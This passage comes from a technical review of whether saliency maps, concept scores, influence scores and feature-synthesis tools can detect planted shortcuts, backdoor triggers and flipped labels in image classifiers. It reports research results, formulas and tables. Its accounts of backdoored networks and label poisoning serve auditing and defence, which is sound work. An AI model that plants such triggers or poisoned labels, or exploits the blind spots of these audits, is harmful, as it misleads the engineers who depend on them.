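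The normal model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three kinds of map. A model trained on entirely random labels, not just 10% flipped, received 1, 2 and 1. But participants mostly rejected that model because it predicted the wrong breeds. They gave the same reason for rejecting a model with a randomized last layer and a model shown breeds it had never learned.

The model with a planted shortcut is a better test of the maps because its predictions gave little sign of the problem. The researchers had given each of the ten breeds its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, and showed participants images with these backgrounds, so the model still gave the right answers. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. For each kind of map, most participants said it did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet the ratings varied widely and some people still recommended the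 model. Noticing an odd map was apparently not enough to make everyone reject it. The study had no group that saw predictions without maps, so we cannot tell how much the maps helped.

### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. To study such cases, the researchers planted three shortcuts: a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers paired each shortcut with one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty.

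The researchers use a "spurious score" to confirm that a network relies on a shortcut. They take images that lack the shortcut and that the network assigns to other classes, add the shortcut, and measure the fraction that the network now assigns to the shortcut's class. If adding the tag moves 90 of 100 hand images into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. They count a network as relying on a shortcut if it scores above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. A high score shows that the shortcut can override the rest of the image, which the 2020 paper's test on empty backgrounds could not show.

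They then compute SSIM scores for different pairings of networks and images. The table gives the results for the tag in hand X-rays.

| Measure | What the researchers compare | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Shortcut network's maps of tagged images, with a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Both networks' maps of untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
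| False alarm | Both networks' maps of tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the mask | Normal network's maps of tagged images, with a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A high known-signal score is good because it means the map highlights the tag. High scores on the other measures are bad. Despite the name, a high cause-for-concern score means that an engineer with only ordinary images would see much the same maps from a faulty network as from a normal one. A high false-alarm score means that a normal network's maps could make it look faulty.

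The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but the normal network's maps match the mask of the tag almost as well. For dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps matched the mask better (0.76) than the shortcut network's (0.71). An engineer who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted therefore could not safely conclude that the network relied on it.

Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal score on all three tasks, and also the highest score for false alarms against the mask. Both results are expected from a method that partly redraws the edges in an image, since printed text has sharp edges. However, some of the highlighting may be accurate, because the normal network might still respond weakly to the tag. A spurious score below 0.1 means only that the tag seldom changes the predicted class.

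Every method failed to detect the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. Known-signal scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks. A heat map can highlight the background, but it doesn't show whether the network is responding to the objects there or to the blur.

### Two clean networks also give different maps

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For the tag, every method except guided backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42 on all three tasks. Under the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, although maps that differ this much might be expected to alert the engineer.

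How to interpret a score of 0.37 depends on how similar the maps of two normal networks are when only their random seeds differ. The score would be a clear warning if two such networks typically scored 0.95, but it would mean nothing if they also typically scored 0.37. The paper reports only averages of its measures and does not give this baseline, although the researchers could have calculated it from the five networks they trained with different seeds for each condition.

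*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) used two sets of chest X-rays to compare saliency maps from two networks of the same design, trained separately on the same data. SmoothGrad's maps had an average similarity of 0.176 on one set and 0.270 on the other. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, reached 0.643 and 0.836.

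If hand X-rays behave similarly, a SmoothGrad score of 0.39 is not evidence of a shortcut, because two normal networks can differ even more. The 2022 paper's conclusion would then be right because, although the faulty network's maps look different, an engineer could not tell this difference from ordinary variation. The comparison is rough, since the images and networks differed and SSIM values can depend on how researchers compute them.

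### Concept scores and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. The user collects images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activity to separate them from other images. The classifier's weights give a direction that represents the concept. TCAV then measures how much the score for a class rises when the activity moves in that direction.

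TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it seemed less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. It had trouble detecting the blur, even by name. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the normal network and the faulty ones, but with so few concepts, the statistical test could easily have missed a real difference. Still, TCAV can only test for concepts that someone has thought to include.

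The third kind of tool ranked training examples by their estimated influence on a prediction. For a test image with a tag, more of the top-ranked training images had tags when the network relied on tags. But to find the shortcut this way, an engineer has to pick a tagged test image and then notice what the top-ranked images share. A common quality score for such rankings is the share of top-ranked examples from the same class as the test image. This score was higher for the networks with shortcuts, so anyone who trusted it would have preferred the faulty network.

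### A second study with 200 people

In the 2022 study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Unlike the 2020 study, this one included participants who saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
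|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that received a warning and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the shortcut model. TCAV may have helped them because it can test for a suspected shortcut by name, while a heat map only highlights a patch that the viewer must interpret.

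Some explanations still helped people slightly when they had no warning. People who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut model one point lower than the normal one. Some of the people who saw these explanations may have noticed a problem but not been sure enough to reject the model. Influential training examples lowered the ratings of both models, so there is no sign that they helped people tell the two apart.

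### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a network with a shortcut.

For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without it, all from different initial weights. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. This provides the missing baseline because the classifier's training set also includes differences among clean networks, so the classifier can succeed on new networks only if the two groups differ consistently.

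The method has a basis in information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of network, a perfect classifier would have an average loss of 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits, between the two kinds' distributions of explanations. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers aren't perfect, so the researchers report accuracy instead, where 0.5 is chance.

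They tested integrated gradients heat maps, influential training examples and a concept-based method on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes. The shortcuts were a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. On the first set, the classifier's accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 with heat maps and 0.80 to 0.89 with influential examples. On the second, it was 0.99 to 1.00 with heat maps and 0.68 to 0.87 with influential examples. The concept-based method did worse on nearly every test but stayed above chance. On the second set, heat maps gave almost perfect accuracy even for images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes.

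Cardozo and colleagues also show that the earlier similarity measures can be misleading. They made artificial heat maps that were either ideal or pure noise. The cause-for-concern score hardly distinguished the two, at 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for noise, while the classifier's accuracy was 0.823 for the ideal maps and 0.512 for noise. In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.00023 between two images of random noise. SSIM contains constants that depend on the expected range of pixel values, which might explain why the two papers' results for noise differ so much. Whatever the reason, comparing SSIM values from different papers is risky.

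The findings of the two 2022 papers are compatible because a heat map can contain information that a person would never notice. Suppose a shortcut makes every heat map 1% dimmer. A person looking at one map could not see this, but a classifier could learn to detect it from thousands of labeled maps, because it reads exact pixel values. The classifier also learns from 140 networks whose status the researchers know, while an engineer usually has one network of unknown status and looks for something odd in a few pictures.

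The classifier also has more information about the shortcut than the paper's title suggests, because its training maps come from networks with that same shortcut, even if the test images lack it. The main experiments do not show whether a classifier trained on maps from networks that rely on stripes would recognize a network that relies on a tag. The classifier could also be using some other consistent difference between the two groups of networks. Cardozo and colleagues did not test people, so their claim that the signal is often invisible rests on their own inspection of the maps.

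### Looking beyond the heat map

Training examples can reveal a shortcut that is absent from the misclassified image and so cannot be highlighted in a heat map of it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on photographs of sheep and cows in which only the sheep photographs had a red square in the corner. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. GradCAM, a heat map method, could not show why, because the misclassified photograph contained no square. When the researchers ranked the training images by influence, the top ones were sheep with the square, and heat maps of those images highlighted the square.

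This improves on the procedure in the 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the engineer had to start from an image with the shortcut. Here the engineer can start from a mistake and look for what the influential images share. This requires access to the training data. It also requires a test set without the shortcut, because otherwise there may be no mistake to investigate. A person must also be able to see the shortcut, and might still miss a slight blur.

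Other researchers are trying to find shortcuts without a human viewer. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the connections between concepts inside a vision transformer, a type of image network. It then searches the map for concepts that the network relies on to recognize a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. It reports shortcuts for classes such as "freight car" and "hummingbird" without anyone labeling them by hand. Since nobody planted these shortcuts, there is no complete list for checking how many the search missed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes finding such correlations as a significant challenge. It notes that sparse autoencoders have shown promise when data is scarce or corrupted, particularly with simple shortcuts, but often fail on inputs unlike the training data.

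## Can visualizations tell a corrupted model from a normally trained one?

Visualizations usually distinguish corrupted image classifiers from normal ones if the corruption lowers accuracy on ordinary images. They often miss corruption that affects only a few kinds of image, and different visualizations miss different faults. The main evidence comes from Denain and Steinhardt, who measured how much visualizations vary among normal networks before looking for corrupted ones. The 2022 study of unknown shortcuts by Adebayo and colleagues did not measure this variation.

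Denain and Steinhardt call their test "counterauditing" because it checks whether an audit based on visualizations finds the planted faults.

### The networks and the visualizations

The 12 reference models, which differ only in their random seeds, are ResNet-50s, a common type of image network. The researchers trained them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared them with 24 anomalous ResNet-50s from seven families:

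- Randomized smoothing (3 models): the training images contain random noise.
- Adversarial training (6): the training images contain small changes chosen to mislead the network.
- Shape bias (1): the training images have altered textures, so the network relies more on shapes.
- Planted shortcut (4): the number of the correct class appears in the corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the training images.
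- Backdoor (6): a trigger in the image makes the network predict a preset class.
- Missing class (3): the training data contain no backpacks, no academic gowns or no Welsh springer spaniels.
- Blurred faces (1): all faces in the training images are blurry.

Denain and Steinhardt call the first three families stark anomalies, because most of these models do noticeably worse on ordinary test images. The other anomalies are subtle. For example, a network trained without images of backpacks misclassifies every backpack, but its overall accuracy barely changes.

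Four of the five visualization methods (guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, GradCAM and Guided GradCAM) produce heat maps. The fifth, called a caricature, records one layer's activity for a given image, then generates a new image that strongly produces the same pattern. The researchers made caricatures for seven layers and averaged the results.

### The anomaly score

For each image, the researchers visualize the suspect model and all the references in the same way. The anomaly score A is the suspect's average distance from the references, divided by the average distance among the references:

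A = S / R

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ d(z, zᵢ)

R = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ d(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Here z is the suspect's visualization, zᵢ is reference i's visualization, and n is 12, which gives 66 pairs of references. The distance d is LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activity they cause in another image network and agrees well with human judgments of similarity. If the suspect's average distance from the references is 0.50, and the references' average distance from each other is 0.40, the score is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25.

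The researchers average this score over 50 random test images. A suspect model counts as detected only if it outscores every normal reference network, so a suspect that scores 1.25 goes undetected if even one reference scores 1.30.

With 12 references, this rule should give a false alarm for about one clean model in 13, because if a new clean network differs from the references only in its random seed, each of the 13 is about equally likely to have the highest score. The true rate could be higher because the formula, taken literally, includes each reference's distance from itself, which is zero. The references therefore average 11/12, or about 0.92, while a new clean network would average about 1. Denain and Steinhardt report no test on additional clean networks, which would have measured the false-alarm rate directly.

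### Which models each method detected

| Anomaly | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | GradCAM | Guided GradCAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Adversarial training | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Shape bias | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Backdoor | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
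| Planted shortcut | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Missing class | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Blurred faces | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Every method detected the stark anomalies, except that three missed the mildest form of adversarial training. But measuring accuracy alone would have shown that something was different about most of these models.

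No method detected a missing class or blurred faces in the training data. The choice of images may explain much of this. A random sample of 50 images from 1,000 classes includes a backpack only about one time in 20. A network that never saw backpacks may work normally on everything else, in which case an accurate visualization would look normal too. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong has the same problem, since ordinary images are the obvious ones to try.

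For backdoors and shortcuts, the results depend on the method. Caricatures detected every backdoored model but only one of the four with a shortcut, while integrated gradients did almost the reverse. The single backdoor that integrated gradients detected could easily be due to chance. With a false alarm rate of one in 13, six clean models would produce at least one alarm about 38% of the time, if the alarms were independent.

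Some results also depend on the distance measure. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six backdoored models with the standard version of LPIPS, one with a version based on another network, and five with a version based on a third. It also detected one of the missing-class models with each of the two non-standard versions. Integrated gradients detected all four shortcuts with every version, so that result is more reliable.

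Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so they regard failures as stronger evidence than successes. Real models differ in much more than their random seeds, which would make an anomaly harder to spot. Half of the backdoored models also had the trigger in 30% to 50% of their training images, far more than a stealthy attacker would use.

### Finding the unusual images

The localization test measures whether a model's visualizations are most abnormal on the images where its behavior is abnormal. For each corrupted model, the researchers took 40 ordinary images and 40 that caused the abnormal behavior, such as images with the trigger. They scored each image separately and used the AUC to measure how well the scores distinguished the two groups. They treated AUCs between 0.4 and 0.6 as indistinguishable from chance.

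| Method | Backdoor | Planted shortcut | Missing class | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.69–0.80 | 0.43–0.69 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94–0.99 | 0.42–0.85 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.85 |
| GradCAM | 0.95–0.99 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.76 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.40–0.74 | 0.79 |
| Caricatures, by layer | 0.37–0.93 | 0.39–0.77 | 0.32–0.67 | 0.28–0.82 |

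Integrated gradients detected only 17% of the backdoored models, yet it separated images with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. These results are compatible because detection compares the suspect model with clean models on ordinary images, which should not activate the backdoor, while localization compares images with and without the trigger in the same model.

Suppose the clean networks score between 0.9 and 1.1, and a backdoored network scores about 1.0 on ordinary images and 1.5 on images with the trigger. The detection test never includes the trigger, so the backdoored network looks normal. In the localization test, every image with the trigger scores higher than every ordinary one, so the AUC is 1.

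The high AUC is therefore of limited use to an auditor, who would need images with the trigger to benefit from it. An auditor with such images could just compare the networks' predictions, because the backdoored network misclassifies nearly all of these images.

Caricatures show the opposite pattern, detecting every backdoored model but mostly failing to pick out the images with the trigger. This may be because training on so many poisoned images changed the network's internal activity on all images, so those with the trigger didn't stand out.

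Missing classes were hard to localize even with the right images. A network trained without any images of backpacks must give a backpack some other label, but it may still base that label on the same pixels, in which case the heat map would look normal.

Integrated gradients did worst, with an AUC of 0.42, on the shortcut network whose training images all contained the class number. Denain and Steinhardt found this surprising. It might be because an ordinary image, with no number in the corner, is unusual for that network.

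### Why other trigger tests reach harsher verdicts

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested seven heat-map methods on 36 backdoored networks and concluded that six of the methods fail to highlight the whole trigger. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that those backdoors were more sophisticated than their own. But half of the 36 networks had a plain gray square as the trigger, so the difference in scoring probably matters more than the backdoors' sophistication.

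Lin and colleagues draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the edges in the heat map. They then divide the area shared by this rectangle and the trigger by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. They also replace everything inside the rectangle with the same region of the original image and check whether the network returns to the correct class.

These two scores often conflict. On a ResNet-50 whose trigger was a small square in the corner of the image, GradCAM's overlap was only 0.16, but replacing the pixels in its rectangle restored the correct class every time. The rectangle was apparently much larger than the trigger. LIME restored the most images in 14 of the 18 networks with several triggers, and Lin and colleagues describe it as the only method that uncovers the whole trigger. But some of its overlaps were below 0.2, and a rectangle around the entire image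 would also have restored every label.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used an even stricter score in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They placed small pictures, such as a smiley face, in images as triggers and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each heat map and a mask of the trigger's location. They compared 16 methods with an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the prediction changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

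A heat map might highlight only the eyes of the smiley face. It passes Denain and Steinhardt's test if the clean networks' maps show nothing there. But it doesn't meet Lin and colleagues' requirement to outline the whole trigger, and its correlation with the full mask is low. The map could still be accurate, because the network may respond to the eyes alone. Lin and colleagues found that leftover pixels from a mostly erased trigger could still cause the wrong prediction. Researchers who know where they put the trigger still don't know which of its pixels the network uses.

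### Searching for a trigger without an example

Heat maps can reveal a trigger only in an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine feature synthesis tools. Most of these generate pictures that push the network toward a chosen class, but one searches for natural images that do so. They planted 12 triggers of three types: small patches, changes to the style of the whole image, and everyday objects. For one of the objects, they took training photographs that happened to contain a fork and changed their labels to "cicada".

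For each tool, 100 people used its visualizations to try to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool raised average accuracy above 50%, and none worked reliably for style triggers. Showing people the output of all nine tools gave the best result, but its lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant.

The task was easier than a real audit because the researchers gave the tools the class that the trigger led to. An auditor would have to search all 1,000 classes and then decide whether any of the pictures were suspicious. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier, since people didn't have to name the trigger themselves.

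### Later work

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a new record on the same benchmark. With the previous best tool, people identified the trigger 49% of the time. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers without multiple-choice options, and two of the five entries got all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Both compared the suspect network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, ranked words by how much more strongly the suspect network responded to each word's concept than the clean network did. Style triggers remained hard to find.

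Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that the test by Lin and colleagues does not guarantee that the trigger alone changes the prediction. Their own test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with those of the clean image, without drawing a rectangle, and measures how often the backdoor still works. They compared nine heat-map methods and found that the results depend on how researchers use them. Gradient methods did better with absolute values than with signed scores, a choice that also affected the label-shuffling results. GradCAM did better explaining the network's final probabilities, while integrated gradients did better explaining the raw scores from which the network computes them. More visible triggers were no easier to locate.

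Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge that clean reference networks are not always available, especially for a large new model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does not need them. It uses a language model to guess what a classifier relies on, generate or edit images to test the guess, and revise it if the classifier responds differently than expected.

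The tool was tested on 130 models with a known dependency, without corrupting any training data. Each model combines two existing networks, one that recognizes an object and one that checks for an attribute. For example, a "bird" detector might give its full score only when the bird is on a beach. This design makes the intended answer clear, but it doesn't test whether a tool can find a dependency that a network learned in training.

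The agent's descriptions predicted the models' responses better than earlier tools' descriptions did, though less well when the dependency was weak. Li and colleagues also built ten models with two dependencies each. The agent found both attributes in four cases out of five when the model required both, but in only one out of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped looking once it had found one that worked.

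## Can influence scores find labels that were deliberately flipped?

Influence scores usually rank flipped labels above correct ones, whereas heat maps hardly reacted to them. The AUC in recent tests ranges from almost 0.9 on handwritten digits to 0.54, barely better than chance, on ordinary photographs. The result depends on the network, whether the wrong labels follow a pattern, and when during training researchers compute the scores. Scores that rank flipped labels well can still be poor predictors of the effect of removing the examples.

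### Estimating the effect of removing an example

Measuring each example's influence directly, by removing it and retraining, would take as many retrainings as there are examples, so Koh and Liang estimate the effect from a single trained model. They give one example z a little extra weight ε in the average loss R(θ) and work out how far the best parameters θ̂ move. If they move by Δ, the gradient of the new total loss must be zero at the new position:

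∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The gradient of R was already zero at θ̂, so for a small move the first term is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of R. The second term is about εg, where g is the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂. Therefore

HΔ + εg ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

Removing z from n examples is the same as setting ε to −1/n. If g′ is the gradient of the loss on some other example z′, removing z changes that loss by about (1/n) g′ᵀH⁻¹g. Self-influence uses the same example in both places:

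self-influence of z = gᵀH⁻¹g

This estimates, up to a factor of 1/n, how much the loss on z would rise if the model had never trained on z. Some papers put a minus sign in front, because giving an example more weight lowers its own loss.

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks generally violate both assumptions, so researchers often add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, H, to keep the calculation stable. H is also enormous, with about 120 trillion entries for a network of 11 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Researchers therefore keep only its diagonal, restrict it to the last layer, or approximate H⁻¹g without writing out H.

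The estimate can still be good. For a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. After each removal, they continued training from the existing parameters instead of restarting from random ones, which avoids much of the random variation between training runs.

### What a flipped label does to the score

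Logistic regression, a simple classifier for two classes, shows why flipped labels should stand out. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label in the dataset, and call r = 1 − p the residual. The gradient for an example with input x is r times x, apart from a sign, so

self-influence = r² × xᵀH⁻¹x

The second factor measures how unusual the input is compared with the rest of the data. Suppose the model gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.95. The residual is 0.05, and r² is 0.0025. If someone flips the label, the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05, so the residual is 0.95 and r² is 0.9025. With the same input and curvature, self-influence is 361 times larger.

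The loss also rises, from about 0.05 to 3.0. In this model the loss depends only on r, so ranking by self-influence differs from ranking by loss only because self-influence includes the factor for unusual inputs. To justify the extra computation, an influence score has to find flipped labels better than a ranking by loss does.

A flexible network may train until it memorizes the wrong label and predicts it with a probability of 0.95. The residual is then 0.05 again, and the flipped example has the same score as a clean one. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) point out in *Integrated Influence* that, with common loss functions, an example the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so the influence function gives it no influence.

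For a memorized wrong label, this estimate is probably very inaccurate. If someone removed the example and retrained the network, it would probably predict the true class, and the loss on the wrong label would be high. The influence function doesn't capture this because it describes only small changes around the final parameters.

### Adding up the whole training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which avoids part of this problem by using the training process as well as its end point. A training step of size η on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ). This lowers the loss on another example z′ by about η∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(z′, θ), where the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. In its ideal form, TracIn adds these reductions over every step that used z.

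Few people keep the parameters from every step, but many save copies, or checkpoints, at regular intervals. The practical version adds the products over those:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

For self-influence, each term is the step size times the squared length of the example's own gradient. No Hessian is needed.

A made-up example with three checkpoints shows the benefit. The numbers are residuals from a logistic model, with inputs of length 1 and equal step sizes.

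| Example | Early residual | Middle residual | Final residual | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Flipped label | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.17 |

The two examples can't be told apart using the final checkpoint alone, but the sum for the flipped one is nearly seven times larger because the model took longer to learn the wrong label.

Pruthi and colleagues saw something similar in a real network. Checkpoints saved after training had settled added little because the gradients were tiny by then. Different checkpoints also exposed different errors, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. The 30th checkpoint ranked more mislabeled deer and frogs near the top, while the 150th ranked more mislabeled trucks there.

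The two methods also measure different things. If a dataset contains two copies of an image, removing one has little effect because the other remains, so each copy has little influence as Koh and Liang define it. TracIn gives both copies a high score if training on them lowered the loss.

Neither kind of self-influence uses the direction of the gradient. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that this can make the scores fail, because a mislabeled example can have a smaller gradient than a clean one even if the two point in opposite directions. In the logistic model, a flipped example with a residual of 0.95 and an input of length 1 has a squared gradient of 0.90. A clean example with a residual of 0.3 and an input of length 4 has a squared gradient of 1.44, so it ranks higher. The Hessian in the influence function can correct for such differences in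 scale, but only if the approximation is good.

### The standard test

Koh and Liang introduced the test that most later papers follow. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails, then trained a logistic regression model on the emails to recognize spam. They then simulated a person who checks the emails and corrects every flipped label, going in order of self-influence, in order of training loss, or in random order. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips. Checking by self-influence uncovered flipped labels faster than either alternative and restored the model's accuracy on new emails sooner.

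Pruthi and colleagues ran the test on a deep network with more realistic errors. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and relabeled 10% of the images with the wrong class that a model trained on correct labels rated most likely. A cat might therefore be labeled a dog, but seldom a truck. A new network trained on the altered data reached 99.6% training accuracy. If they measured accuracy against the altered labels, the network had memorized at least 96% of the wrong ones.

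The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images. A person checking those 10,000 images would find over 4,000 errors. The influence function's ranking had less than half of the errors in its first 20%. Both methods used only the network's last layer, but TracIn used several checkpoints. The influence function used only the parameters from the end of training, when the network had probably memorized most of the wrong labels.

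Ko and colleagues found the influence function even weaker on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which they had assigned to random classes. Finding 80% of the errors would require checking about 75% of the images in the order it ranked them, compared with 80% in random order. Their own method changes the trained model slightly with a few extra steps on the examples in question, then compares each example's loss before and after. They report that it found over 80% of the errors in the first 300 images. Since they reassigned 400 images, this is possible only if the random class was sometimes the correct one. About 360 images would then have had wrong labels, including nearly all of the first 300. Their detection results don't include TracIn, so they don't show whether using several checkpoints would have been enough.

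More recent papers report AUCs. Yang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 1,000 images. They compared their own method with the influence function, TracIn and TRAK, which compresses each gradient with a random projection and then corrects for curvature. All four methods had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.89 on MNIST's handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, TracIn fell to 0.68, the best method reached 0.74, and the influence function ran out of memory.

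In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) corrupted 10% of the labels in a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. TracIn detected the corrupted labels with an AUC of 0.54 on a ResNet-18 and 0.71 on a vision transformer. The paper's formula for TracIn uses only one set of parameters, so memorization may explain some of the poor performance. To improve the scores, they learned how much weight to give each layer's gradients. They took the training examples that an existing method ranked highest, provisionally treated that ranking as correct, and adjusted the weights to make those examples stand out more. This raised TracIn's AUC to 0.61 on the ResNet-18 and 0.84 on the vision transformer.

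### When the wrong labels follow a pattern

Random flips are easier to find than many real errors because correctly labeled examples surround each wrong one. Suppose a model cannot distinguish the images in some group and gives them all the same prediction. If 10% of the group's labels are wrong, the model's best prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.9. A wrong label then has a residual of 0.9 and a correct one 0.1. Self-influence scales with the square of the residual, so it is 81 times higher for the wrong label. The factor falls to 16 when 20% of the labels are wrong and to 1 when half are. When more than half are wrong, the correct labels have the higher self-influence and are mistaken for the errors.

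Random flips spread errors roughly evenly across groups, while a systematic mistake can concentrate them in one. If a clinic mislabels every scan from one machine, and those scans make up 10% of the data, the overall error rate is the same as in the standard test, but each wrong label has many similar examples that support it.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested a moderate version of this problem. They trained a small network to distinguish handwritten fours from nines after relabeling 20% of the nines as fours. They then calculated how much each training image had raised the average loss on the test images that the network misclassified, rather than using self-influence.

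At one threshold, this flagged almost 90% of the flipped nines and only 0.4% of the other images, or roughly 1,070 real errors and 40 false alarms. However, the researchers chose that threshold knowing which labels were wrong, which an auditor would not know.

The method did worse on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. The flipped X-rays again had higher scores on average, but many others also scored highly. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. The researchers consider this more than chance would suggest, though it is only one example. If 20% of all the images had been flipped, ten random images would include at least three flipped ones about 32% of the time. The actual probability was lower because only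 positive labels were changed.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the X-rays well and that a Hessian for only the last layer may be too crude. Some of the apparent false alarms could also be mistakes already in the dataset.

Their approach requires a correctly labeled test set. If the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, a network that has learned the mistake will appear to classify the test images correctly, leaving no errors to trace. Self-influence needs no test set, but it works less well as similar wrong labels accumulate.

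### Different seeds, different scores

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) checked whether influence scores stay the same when only an arbitrary detail of training changes. They trained small networks to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST and scored the influence of 1,000 training images on each of 200 test images. The table gives the rank correlations between scores from pairs of networks. For the last column, they averaged the scores over 20 networks and compared the result with the average over another 20.

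| Method | Different initial weights | Different data order | Different batch size | Averages over 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the example and retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

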